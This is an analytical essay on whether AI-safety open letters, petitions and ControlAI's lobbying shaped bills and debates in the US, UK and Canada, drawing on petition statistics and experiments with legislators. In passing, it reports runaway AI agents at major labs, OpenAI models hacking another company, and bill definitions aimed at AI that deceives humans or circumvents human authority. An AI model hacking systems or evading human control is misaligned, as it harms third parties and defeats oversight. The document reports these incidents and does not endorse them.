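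On 17 April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament, most of them working on the EU's AI Act, published an open letter that referred to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist statements but agreed with its core message that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised to write rules into the act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, and asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to convene a summit. This is the best evidence that the pause letter reached people who were writing a law. But the member states' governments had already put general-purpose AI into their version of the act in December 2022, so Parliament would probably have covered these models without the letter.

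The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 is a similar case. The senators' opening statements were about ChatGPT, but senators later asked the witnesses about the proposed pause. Gary Marcus, one of the witnesses, had signed the letter. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and did not plan to start within six months, though he thought the letter had framed the problem wrongly. The letter therefore influenced part of what the hearing covered and led OpenAI's chief executive to speak publicly about the company's plans, but this does not show that it caused the hearing.

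The evidence that the pause letter influenced the two White House actions is weaker. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, none of whom had signed the letter. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that required companies to report on the training runs that used the most computing power and on large computing clusters. The letter had recommended tracking such clusters, but this is only slight evidence of influence because researchers had proposed monitoring computing power before the letter came out. The order doesn't mention the letter, and the day after the letter made the news, the White House said a comprehensive process on AI was already under way. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a Mission: Impossible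 film whose villain is a rogue AI.

The British AI summit at Bletchley Park has a clearer link to the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement than to the pause letter. The government announced the summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement. In a speech shortly before the summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts. The statement clearly influenced the speech, but it is less certain that it influenced the decision to hold a summit. Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement, and the government's account of that meeting already mentioned existential threats. All three executives then signed the statement. They could have persuaded Sunak in person, and the statement could still have helped him explain the policy to the public afterwards.

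### The data centre moratorium bill

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 25 March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. The bill opens with 16 "findings", facts that explain why Congress should act but don't require anyone to do anything. Fourteen of them each concern a single person. One gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, for example, and another describes Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a data centre the size of Manhattan. The other two quote open letters, which are FLI's two best-known campaigns.

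One of these names the pause letter and quotes a long passage from it, including the demand for a six-month pause. The other quotes the 2025 superintelligence statement without giving its title and attributes it to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and "other technology leaders". These quotations would be surprising if nobody in Sanders's office had read the letters, so they are nearly conclusive evidence that the letters reached the drafters. They are much weaker evidence that the letters changed the bill.

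The drafters wrote that "more than 1,000" business leaders, scientists and researchers had signed the pause letter, and named Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Evan Sharp, a co-founder of Pinterest. FLI's page lists 31,810 signatories. The smaller number matches news reports from the letter's first days, so the drafters may have relied on press coverage. They gave no number for the superintelligence statement, although FLI had announced more than 120,000 signatures the previous November.

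The drafters wanted to show that experts and industry leaders had called for a pause, and tens of thousands of unknown names wouldn't have helped. A senator who wanted to show that voters cared could have used the larger totals. If anything in these two campaigns influenced the bill, it was most likely the text and the famous names, which FLI would have had even if it had never opened the letters to the public.

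The bill's requirements also differ from what the letters asked for. Companies would have to stop building or upgrading AI data centres, which the bill defines partly by a power demand above 20 megawatts, until Congress passed further laws. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers, and stop data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. New data centres would have to create union jobs. Meanwhile, the Secretary of Energy would report every quarter on each centre's water use, wastewater and noise.

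The bill has little in common with the pause letter, which asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems. Under the bill, labs could keep training in their existing data centres. The closest match is government approval before release, since the letter also recommended new regulators. Local opposition to data centres better explains the rest of the bill.

### Do drafters follow letters or collect them?

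A sceptic would say that staff decide what a bill will do and then look for impressive people who seem to agree, and the findings seem to fit that view. Many of the people quoted, including Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison and the chief executive of Ford, were predicting or promoting automation and had not called for a moratorium of any kind. Sanders also called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, before he had this text. In a Senate speech on 25 February, a month before the bill, he called AI and robotics the start of the most profound technological revolution in world history (Congressional Record, 2026).

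This objection makes a quotation weaker evidence of influence. If drafters looking for support would have quoted the pause letter half the time even without being influenced by it, the 20% in the table becomes 50%. A quotation is then only 1.2 times as likely with influence as without it, and finding one raises the probability of influence from 50% to just 55%.

Still, both open letters came out before December 2025, so Sanders could have read them before choosing the policy. Even an offhand quotation can later help a bill gain supporters, since a colleague who thinks of a moratorium as a fringe idea may be more willing to co-sponsor one that Wozniak and Hinton appear to support. A researcher could test this by asking co-sponsors why they joined and checking whether they refer to the letter in their own speeches.

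Sanders's record would help show whether the pause letter influenced him or was cited to support a view he already held. A researcher could search his speeches, interviews and posts for his first mention of the letter and compare the date with his first call for a moratorium. If the letter comes up first, and he gives it as a reason for wanting to slow AI down, it may have influenced him. If it appears only in the findings and the accompanying press release, a staffer probably added it. The best evidence would be the office's first instructions to the Senate's professional drafters, but these are confidential.

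### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It is much closer to the campaigns' demands than the March bill. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

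Neither the announcement nor the summary mentions a petition or open letter. The announcement cites runaway AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and the companies' broken promises. On a call with reporters described in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders argued that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control shouldn't be allowed to build more advanced products, and he compared the danger to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar argued that no other industry may set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

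An office's silence about a letter is usually weak evidence that the letter had no influence, but Sanders's office had quoted two of the letters six months earlier, so it knew about them and was willing to use them. If such an office had an 80% chance of citing a letter that influenced it, instead of the 60% assumed above, its silence would lower the probability of influence from 50% to 20%, not 33%. The 20% estimate is probably a little low, because by September the office could quote messages that runaway AI agents had sent to each other, and a letter from 2023 would have seemed dated by comparison.

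The wording of the ban also suggests that its drafters did not start from FLI's statement. The passage of the statement quoted in the March bill sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition, but the September announcement describes a permanent ban. Drafters working from FLI's text would probably have kept the conditions or explained why they dropped them.

ControlAI may be a more likely influence on Sanders's bill, though the evidence is thin. Roll Call reports that the bill also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. A British bill that ControlAI drafted also restricts precursors to superintelligence, and both bills tell the government to seek an international ban. ControlAI has said it is working with legislators in other countries on similar laws, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’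 AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons. But people who write about AI safety often discuss precursors, so Sanders's staff could have found the idea elsewhere. Comparing the two bills clause by clause for shared phrases that are uncommon elsewhere could help test the connection.

Signatures played a part after the bill was drafted. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, signed on in support. Their names may have brought the bill more attention, but the same story reports that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

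Members of the public also signed in support of the bill, but only after the announcement. A user named Michael created the Resistbot petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 10 September, and its page listed 1,309 signers. The petition repeats Casar's claim from the announcement that AI is less regulated than the average food truck. People who signed in the first 13 days did so before the sponsors had released the bill's full text.

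Another American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the federal government order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked another company. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), they acted in light of that admission. Few offices can write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party in two days, so the idea was probably older and the incident determined when the bill came out. Lieu had also signed the extinction statement in 2023, which shows that he was already worried by then, but not that signing caused his worry.

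### Debates in Westminster

In the British records, unlike the American ones, a politician thanks a campaign group by name. When the House of Commons debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, the MP who opened the debate thanked two members of PauseAI, Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock, for their help in preparing (*Wednesday 10th December 2025*, on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes the parliamentary record). This is strong evidence that PauseAI helped with the debate, because the MP gained nothing by saying it and is unlikely to have thanked people who did nothing. It also supports PauseAI UK's account that it proposed the debate and drafted some of the speeches. PauseAI wasn't the only source of help, since the MP also thanked a colleague and someone who wrote a book about superintelligence.

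ControlAI says that it "sparked" two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Lord Fairfax secured the one on 8 January. In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026*, the opening speech ends by appealing to the government to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, including extinction, and warning that there may be only about five years to do so. This is almost exactly ControlAI's message, as one would expect if ControlAI had briefed the speaker, but books and newspapers carried the same warning that winter. ControlAI's claim about this debate can be true only if it spoke to Fairfax, or to someone who persuaded him, before he asked for the debate (a hoop test).

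The debate on 29 January shows peers influencing one another. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026*, one speaker wanted Britain to lead on international rules for superintelligence and cited arms treaties as an example of what such rules could achieve. The speaker also repeated a point Baroness Harding had made in the chamber that Monday, that Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. This fits the account of ControlAI's García Martínez, who wrote that interest was spreading from one parliamentarian to the next. It also makes it harder to determine how much of that interest ControlAI caused, because a peer who got the idea from Harding may never have met ControlAI's staff.

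García Martínez also mentions that ControlAI staff attended one of the debates by invitation. Someone in Parliament therefore associated them with the subject, but the invitation doesn't show that they helped bring about the debate.

### Canadian hearings and the British amendment

ControlAI also credits one staff member's work with bringing about the Canadian hearings. Canadian committees publish their minutes, transcripts and witness lists, so a researcher could find out which member proposed each set of hearings and when. ControlAI would then need to show that it had briefed that member beforehand. The researcher would also need to check whether the committee was already planning to study AI. If it was, ControlAI may only have added superintelligence to the agenda or suggested witnesses, which would still be an achievement for one person but is different from causing the hearings.

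The record is better for an amendment to a British cyber security bill, known as NC12 (NC stands for "new clause"). It proposed giving the government last-resort powers to order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency. ControlAI says on its website that it advised on the amendment and that more than 10 MPs support it. The claim to have advised is modest, and the MPs who signed the amendment could easily contradict it if it were false. The OpenAI incident of July can't have prompted the amendment, because lgonza's study of ControlAI, which counts the group's supporters up to 5 May 2026, already mentions it.

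An amendment with a dozen or so supporters is far short of a majority of the 650 MPs. ControlAI's link to the amendment is well documented, but ControlAI could be linked to a change in the law only if the government accepted the amendment or enough MPs outvoted the government.

### Alex Sobel's bill

The clearest case of influence in any country is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI drew up the bill, so a researcher does not have to infer influence from a quotation, as in American cases. ControlAI has also published its own draft, and its website invites parliamentarians to get in touch if they want to table "our bill". On the same site, the actor and writer Stephen Fry urged MPs to introduce ControlAI's text as a private member's bill. ControlAI therefore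 had a text before it had Sobel as a sponsor.

The stated purpose of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* is to prevent the development of superintelligence within the UK. The bill would create criminal offences to enforce the ban and oblige the government to seek a global one. Without ControlAI, the bill would not exist in this form. Sobel might have introduced a different bill on AI, or one on another subject.

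The signatures that played some part in this were politicians'. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that he had joined a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation. The list may have helped ControlAI find a sponsor, or made sponsoring the bill feel less lonely. Sobel may have agreed to sign the statement and introduce the bill after the same conversation. But if he signed first and agreed to introduce the bill later, the statement served as a step towards a larger commitment, which would be a good reason to collect lawmakers' signatures.

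The bill probably won't become law. Private members' bills rarely do, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support the ban but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. If those measures become law, ControlAI may well seek some credit for them.

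Several other things will have pushed ministers in the same direction. By the end of July 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, who appointed an AI minister to attend cabinet. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Britain, called that appointment significant, according to Ahmed. Financial regulators around the world had been warning about the most advanced AI models, and the OpenAI incident had happened a few weeks earlier. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, which gives ministers a reason to have an AI policy to present.

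A researcher could compare the government's eventual text with ControlAI's. Sobel's bill defines the systems it would ban partly by their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. Two drafters are unlikely to choose those verbs in that order independently, so the same list in a government bill would be strong evidence that officials had worked from ControlAI's draft. If the list didn't appear, ControlAI might still have helped put the subject on ministers' agenda, but the evidence for that would have to come from the ministers and officials who decided to act.

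## Petitions and constituent pressure on other issues

Governments have answered thousands of petitions on subjects other than AI, and researchers have run experiments that randomly assigned which legislators heard from their constituents. The petitions provide a base rate for comparison, and the experiments have a control group of legislators whom the campaign did not contact, which is impossible for a worldwide letter about AI.

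### How often governments do what petitions ask

Most petitions get very few signatures. Brookings' *Online Campaigning Part 3* describes an analysis of 19,789 petitions on the British government's website between August 2011 and February 2013. Half of them got a single signature. Only 0.7%, about 140 petitions, reached the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response, and 0.1%, about 20, reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. The British petition for a global ban on superintelligence got 63 signatures, more than at least half of these petitions.

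The government and Parliament have run a joint petitions site since 2015. A researcher and three doctoral students took all 460 petitions submitted to it between June 2017 and November 2019 that gathered at least 10,000 signatures, and checked whether the authorities had, by the end of 2022, done what each one asked. Two people assessed every petition separately, and the group then discussed each one until everyone agreed.

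| Petitions | Number | Share whose demand the authorities met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All with at least 10,000 signatures | 460 | 22% |
| 100,000 signatures or more | 76 | 20% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 signatures | 384 | 22% |
| Asking to keep a policy | 33 | 52% |
| Asking to change a policy | 427 | 19% |
| Subject not in the ruling party's manifesto, government opposed | 161 | 2% |

If the petitions of 2011 to 2013 resemble the later ones, roughly one British petition in 650 both reached 10,000 signatures and had its request granted.

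Political scientists have two main theories about how the number of signatures on a petition affects politicians. The first is that politicians use signatures to judge how many voters care, so more signatures should mean more success. The second is that signing online takes so little effort that politicians discount it, and may even suspect that an interest group is behind a very popular petition on an obscure subject. The British figures fit neither theory well. The 76 petitions above 100,000 signatures did slightly worse than the rest, and the number of signatures had no statistically significant effect in any of the researchers' regression models. One petition, which asked for a law requiring people to check cats hit by cars for a microchip, fell short of 100,000 signatures in its second round and passed that number in its third, but got the same response both times.

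But 76 is a small sample, so the margin of error on the 2-point gap between large and small petitions is about 10 points, and large petitions could succeed up to 8 points more often. The figures rule out a doubling of a petition's chances at 100,000 names, but not a modest benefit. The two groups also differ in subject. Petitions with hundreds of thousands of names tend to be about divisive national issues, such as a second referendum on EU membership, on which ministers have already taken a side. Comparing petitions just above and just below the threshold would be a fairer test, but there were too few of them.

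The government's opinion of a petition predicted the result far better. Petitions that ministers supported in their official response had 35 times the odds of success of those they opposed. The researcher took this to mean that they were about 34 times more likely to succeed, but odds aren't probabilities. Petitions that the manifesto and ministers both opposed succeeded about 7.5% of the time, which is odds of 0.08 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 35 gives 2.8 to 1, a probability of about 74%, which is about ten times as high. This is consistent with the 64 to 79% success rate of petitions that the manifesto and ministers both supported.

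### Why a met demand isn't proof of influence

The successful petitions counted in the 22% include one for voter identification at all elections, which the ruling party's manifesto already supported. Another asked the government to stop fracking, a method of extracting gas by fracturing rock. The government halted it in England in November 2019 after drilling in Lancashire had caused an earthquake, which explains the decision better than the signatures do.

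The 52% success rate of petitions to keep a policy needs even more careful interpretation, because a government can satisfy such a petition by doing nothing. The 460 petitions include one asking ministers to ban driven grouse shooting and another asking them not to, so one of the two had to succeed. Opposed pairs like this would have a combined success rate of 50% even if petitions had no influence.

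The researcher argued that petitions still mattered where the government agreed with them, because it left many of its promises unkept and the petitions reminded it that voters cared. This is possible, but testing it would require comparing the share of manifesto promises the government kept among those with petitions and those without. If it kept 70% of each group, the petitions made no difference.

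The White House counted success more strictly. According to Pew Research Center's *White House responses and policy impact of petitions* (2016), 268 petitions on We the People, the Obama administration's site, reached the threshold for an official response in nearly five years. The White House credited three with concrete results:

- a petition with 114,322 signatures to let people unlock their mobile phones, which Congress made legal in 2014
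- a petition that changed President Obama's position on conversion therapy for LGBTQ+ minors, after which he supported state bans
- a petition to give the baseball player Yogi Berra the Presidential Medal of Freedom

The three petitions are 1.1% of those that reached the threshold, and fewer than one in 100,000 of the more than 350,000 created in the site's first few years. The British 22% is the share of demands that the authorities met for any reason, while the American 1.1% is the share of petitions that the authorities said were responsible for the outcome. The White House ran the site and wanted people to use it, so it had little reason to leave out a good example, but it may have overlooked petitions that influenced a decision without prompting it.

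Petitions that reached the threshold usually got a reply and little else. The White House answered more than 30 petitions on gun control with one statement, and it declined to comment on the case in 15% of its responses. A petition to build a Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from Star Wars, passed the threshold with 34,435 signatures. That is more than the pause letter has, which suggests that signing takes little effort.

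### What petitioners and MPs think petitions are for

Few petitioners judge their petitions only by whether the government did what they asked. *'Success' and online political participation* (Wright, 2015) draws on interviews with or surveys of about a hundred people who had created petitions on an earlier British site, run from Downing Street until 2010. Nearly all their petitions had passed the 500 signatures required for an official reply. Most had broad aims. One petitioner had asked the government to drop its legal appeal against the Chagos islanders' right to go home. The government went ahead, but the petitioner still thought the petition a moderate success at "drumming up support" and getting attention.

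Most of them also treated the petition as one part of a longer campaign. A campaigner against home information packs, which house sellers had to provide, called the petitions extra straws on the camel's back. That campaign also included lobbying, press coverage and parliamentary debates, and the next government abolished the packs soon after taking office. The people who ran such campaigns found it hard to say what the petition had added.

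Wright's interviews make it more plausible that the Future of Life Institute valued the debate over its pause letter for its own sake, since many petitioners with no connection to AI value publicity in the same way. But Wright interviewed them after the government had replied or failed to reply, when they already knew whether they had won. Nobody had asked them on launch day what they hoped to achieve, so the interviews can't show how many had lowered their goals since then.

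Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. When another researcher asked people who had petitioned the Scottish Parliament whether they considered their petition a success, more than three-quarters said no. They may have been judging only whether their demand was met, or they may have disliked how officials treated them, which also annoyed many of Wright's interviewees. A former Labour minister told Wright the Downing Street petitions were "useless, pointless and pernicious", the last because they led people to believe signing would change policy.

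For *The value of 'between-election' political participation*, Matthews (2020) interviewed and surveyed MPs and parliamentary officials in 2018 and 2019. The MPs were mostly apathetic about e-petitions and occasionally hostile. They agreed that petitions strengthened the link between Parliament and the public, but thought one-to-one contact was the best way for a constituent to be heard. They also worried that petitions filled the agenda with urgent but unimportant matters and amplified the views of people who were already vocal.

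MPs have reasons to play down petitions, which bypass them, and few would admit that one had changed their vote. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what they respect than of what influences them. But campaigners also seem to give signature counts less weight. In interviews about five animal welfare petitions in the 2019 to 2024 Parliament, petitioners said they put winning over individual MPs ahead of reaching the official thresholds. ControlAI made a similar choice when it asked lawmakers, rather than the public, to sign its statement.

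### What 1.5 million petitions make possible

With enough petitions, researchers can get better evidence than participants' own accounts. In 2023, Change.org, the largest independent petition site, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access ten weeks before users in Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions for *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* and used Australia as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences analysis.

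The researchers could check for parallel trends in 64 weeks of earlier data containing about 236,000 petitions. They got consistent results when they added New Zealand, India and China to the comparison.

The tool made petitions about 55 words longer, on a median of 110, raised their reading difficulty by a grade and a half, and made them more alike. But the share that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 7.74), and the share that got a comment within 30 days hardly changed. Only 28% of the petitions reached ten signatures.

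These figures compare people who had access to the tool with people who did not. The researchers estimate that just over half of those with access used it. If the tool affected only the people who used it, the drop among them was close to 9 points.

Before the tool arrived, longer petitions with more varied vocabulary tended to do better. The link weakened once software could supply length and vocabulary to anyone. Length had probably been a sign of something else, such as an author who cared enough to write 300 words and then press friends for signatures. Similarly, the famous AI letters were short, had Nobel laureates at the top and came out just after the release of a frightening model. An organizer who copies all three features may still get nowhere, because some of them accompanied success without causing it.

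Corpus and colleagues measured signatures and comments, so their results don't show whether petitions influence governments. An organizer could also use a staggered launch to test this, by opening the same campaign in a dozen countries in random order and counting legislators' actions in each.

### Experiments on legislators' votes

In 2011 a health charity in Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, built an experiment into the campaign. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short account of a boy who had killed himself after older pupils assaulted him, and offered to connect them immediately to their own legislator's office to ask for a yes vote. Legislators in the control group got no such calls, and the others were each assigned a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

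On the final vote, the legislators assigned to get calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls may be enough.

The estimate is imprecise because Michigan has only 148 legislators. If four in five would have voted for the bill anyway, and the experiment had split legislators evenly between those who received calls and those who did not, the margin of error would be about 13 points, as large as the estimated effect. Bergan and Cole reduced the error by dividing legislators into similar groups before assigning the calls, and by adjusting for party and voting record. The true effect could still be much smaller than 12 points, and the trial was too small to tell whether 65 calls work better than 22.

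An earlier trial by Bergan in New Hampshire, published in 2009, used emails. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post that reviews both trials, reports that Bergan's found 20 points more support after an average of three messages. The post concludes that messaging campaigns are probably very cost-effective. It would be odd if three emails really did more than several dozen phone calls. Small trials often produce large estimates by luck, and large estimates are easier to publish. Still, two trials with results in the same direction are better evidence than one.

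Legislators can also respond to their voters' opinions when no voters contact them. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their district wanted than those who received no results.

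Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the New Mexico data, assuming that some legislators had shared the poll results with colleagues in the control group, and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as first reported. ControlAI's supporters in Parliament introduce colleagues to it, so a trial that briefed randomly chosen MPs would probably underestimate the effect of the briefings for the same reason.

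Information about constituents' opinions can influence legislators only if they look at it. For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 American legislators to use a website that showed what their constituents thought. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, 11% opened it in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better afterwards at judging their constituents' opinions. The New Mexico legislators got figures for their own district on proposals before them that summer, while Kalla and Porter offered general data that legislators had to look up. A signature total on an organizer's website is more like Kalla and Porter's data.

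### Emails to Canadian MPs

The Canadian experiment comes closest to what AI campaigns ask their supporters to do. In *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?*, Wynes, Kotcher and Donner (2021) worked with a Canadian non-profit whose supporters emailed their MPs, asking them to post a short message about climate change and health on Twitter. The experiment covered 335 MPs, and one posted the text.

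The researchers then read and classified 18,776 of the MPs' tweets. MPs who got more emails posted somewhat more in favour of climate action, but the relationship was only marginally significant. A conference abstract from the year before with the same title, *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* (2020), reported no overall increase but some sign of one among MPs of the governing Liberal Party. An effect that shows up only in one party, or only at the edge of significance, may not be real. If the number of emails also depended on how many constituents chose to write, the MPs who got the most probably represented greener districts and would have posted more about the climate anyway.

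Interviews with the MPs' staff help explain the weak result. In The Conversation's *Tweets, emails or hand-written notes*, Wynes reports that most staffers found phone calls, handwritten letters and personal emails more persuasive than form emails. One pointed out that someone has to open and read a letter, whereas emails arrive in bulk and get a quick look. But offices also send their party's headquarters a tally of what constituents contact them about, in which a form email counts the same as a handwritten letter. A copied message may therefore have no effect on the MP who receives it but still add to a count that the party consults when it writes its platform, which an experiment on individual MPs would not detect.

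Tweets are also a doubtful measure of success. *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators* (Wynes, Dickau and colleagues, 2023) found no connection between how often members of Congress tweeted about the climate in the six months before the 2020 election and how they voted on climate issues. The same doubt applies to ControlAI's count of public declarations, though giving a speech about human extinction is much harder than tweeting about clean air.

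### Four experiments with lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) present the most discouraging evidence on whether lobbying works. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each, they randomly chose which legislators received the lobbyist's information about a bill or budget item already before them.

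Three of the experiments used emails about funding for higher education and measured whether legislators tweeted their support. In the first, 1.4% of legislators who got the lobbyist's research report did so, compared with 2.9% of those who got only a request to tweet. In the second, the rates were 2.4% and 3.4%. In the third, nobody in either group tweeted. These rates are so low that tweets may have been the wrong way to measure the emails' effect.

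The other experiment is more relevant to AI campaigns because it resembles ControlAI's briefings. A disabled veteran who had once worked in the legislature was assigned to explain veterans' bills to 24 legislators in their offices, and he met 22 of them. Legislators co-sponsored 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain to them and 16.3% of those in the control group. After adjustment for differences between the bills, the effect was −1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, so an increase of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

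A member of the legislature's own staff gave the same information to other legislators, who co-sponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral staffer more than a lobbyist. The raw percentages overstate the evidence for this, because the staffer happened to get two bills that were popular anyway. After adjustment, the staffer's effect is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which could be chance, although the same staffer had a similar effect in an experiment the year before.

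These results bear on briefings but aren't evidence against petitions, because the lobbyists supplied technical facts and put no pressure on anyone. Legislators may already have known how they felt about veterans, whereas García Martínez found that most British lawmakers knew little about AI beyond ChatGPT. The experiments also started when the bills were nearly final. Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when someone is deciding what to put in a bill, which is when ControlAI influenced Alex Sobel's bill.

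In an experiment by Yan (2020), a call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support its bill, while calls from constituents seemed to have some effect. In another by Grose and colleagues (2022), lobbyists changed a legislator's position only when they took the legislator's staffer out to dinner.

| Experiment | What legislators received | Outcome | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
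| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails each | Vote on a bill | 20 points more support |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Calls from constituents | Vote on a bill | About 12 points more support |
| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Poll results for their district | Votes on spending | Much closer to district opinion |
| Kalla and Porter, United States | Access to constituents' opinions | Accuracy about those opinions | None |
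| Wynes and colleagues, Canada | Emails from constituents | Tweets about climate | Marginal |
| Camp and colleagues, two states | A lobbyist's information | Co-sponsorship or tweets | None detected |

The larger effects all come from state legislative votes on specific measures, on subjects that had attracted little national attention. These effects can't all generalize. Camp and colleagues refer to the "piranha problem", the statistical argument that a single outcome can't have many large, independent causes. If three emails reliably moved a vote by 20 points, and so did each of the other things that reach a legislator's office in a week, votes would swing almost at random, and they don't.

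### Which results apply to AI

Bergan warned that calls would presumably matter less on well-publicized issues where the parties have taken sides. The bullying bill got little press, and legislators had no fixed party line to follow. AI legislation looked similar in 2024, when ControlAI began its briefings. By September 2026 dozens of members of Congress were talking about the dangers of AI, so a call to Congress about AI probably matters less now than it would have two years earlier.

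State legislatures are a more promising place to repeat the Michigan experiment, since several are considering AI bills. A trial of 1,000 legislators across several states, with half of them getting calls, would have a margin of error of about 6 points. That would be enough to confirm an effect as large as Michigan's or to show that Michigan's result was a fluke, but not to detect an effect of 3 points.

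In every trial that found a clear effect on votes, legislators heard from or about their own constituents. A letter open to signatories worldwide makes that connection less clear. Brookings cites a White House petition against the "Bolivarian communist expansion in Brazil" that Brazilians appear to have written and mostly signed. It passed the threshold with some 142,000 signatures, but most of its signatories apparently couldn't vote for the president. The British site accepts signatures only from British citizens and UK residents, so an MP can learn more about constituents' views from 10,000 signatures there than from 10,000 on the Future of Life Institute's statement.

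If half of the statement's 71,390 signatories lived in the United States and were spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each representative would have about 82 of them as constituents. That is more than the 65 calls in the largest Michigan group, but those callers each spoke to a legislator's office about a coming vote, and nobody has told members of Congress which of their constituents signed. An organizer with signatories' postcodes could make the total more useful by asking them to call their representatives.

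ControlAI asked British MPs to sign a warning about superintelligence, and few did, even though its supporters wrote to their own MPs. This doesn't contradict the Michigan result, because the callers there made an easier request, a yes vote on a bill against bullying.

Small local petitions often have a connection between signers and decision-makers that global ones lack. A parent in Western Australia started one in 2012 to save three trees beside a primary school and got 399 signatures, mostly from neighbours whose names he recognized. The petition website emailed the state's education minister each time someone signed. The trees survived, though they might have survived without the petition.

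What a petition demands also affects its chances. In Britain, the best base rate for a superintelligence ban is probably the 2% in the last row of the first table (three successes among 161 petitions), because ministers have said they won't support a ban and it was not in their party's manifesto. A petition for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems would start from a better position, because Labour promised this in 2024. If ministers no longer support it, the relevant success rates are 21% for petitions with fewer than 100,000 signatures and zero for those with more.

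The American evidence is similar. Political scientists who followed 98 issues in Washington found that the defenders of existing policy got what they wanted on 58. The government made substantial changes on 27 of the other 40 and marginal changes on 13. A campaign for a pause or a ban should therefore expect a long period without policy change, and a run of failures is weak evidence that it is making no progress. The most clearly successful petition on We the People asked the government to reverse a recent change. Unlocking a phone had been legal until a Library of Congress ruling in 2012.

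AI campaigns sometimes also defend the status quo. Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws, and a petition against that asks legislators to leave things as they are. British petitions of this kind succeeded 52% of the time, largely because governments leave most things alone. A comparison of AI groups' success rates would have to separate these campaigns from those seeking new laws, or the groups that mostly defend existing laws would look more persuasive than they are.
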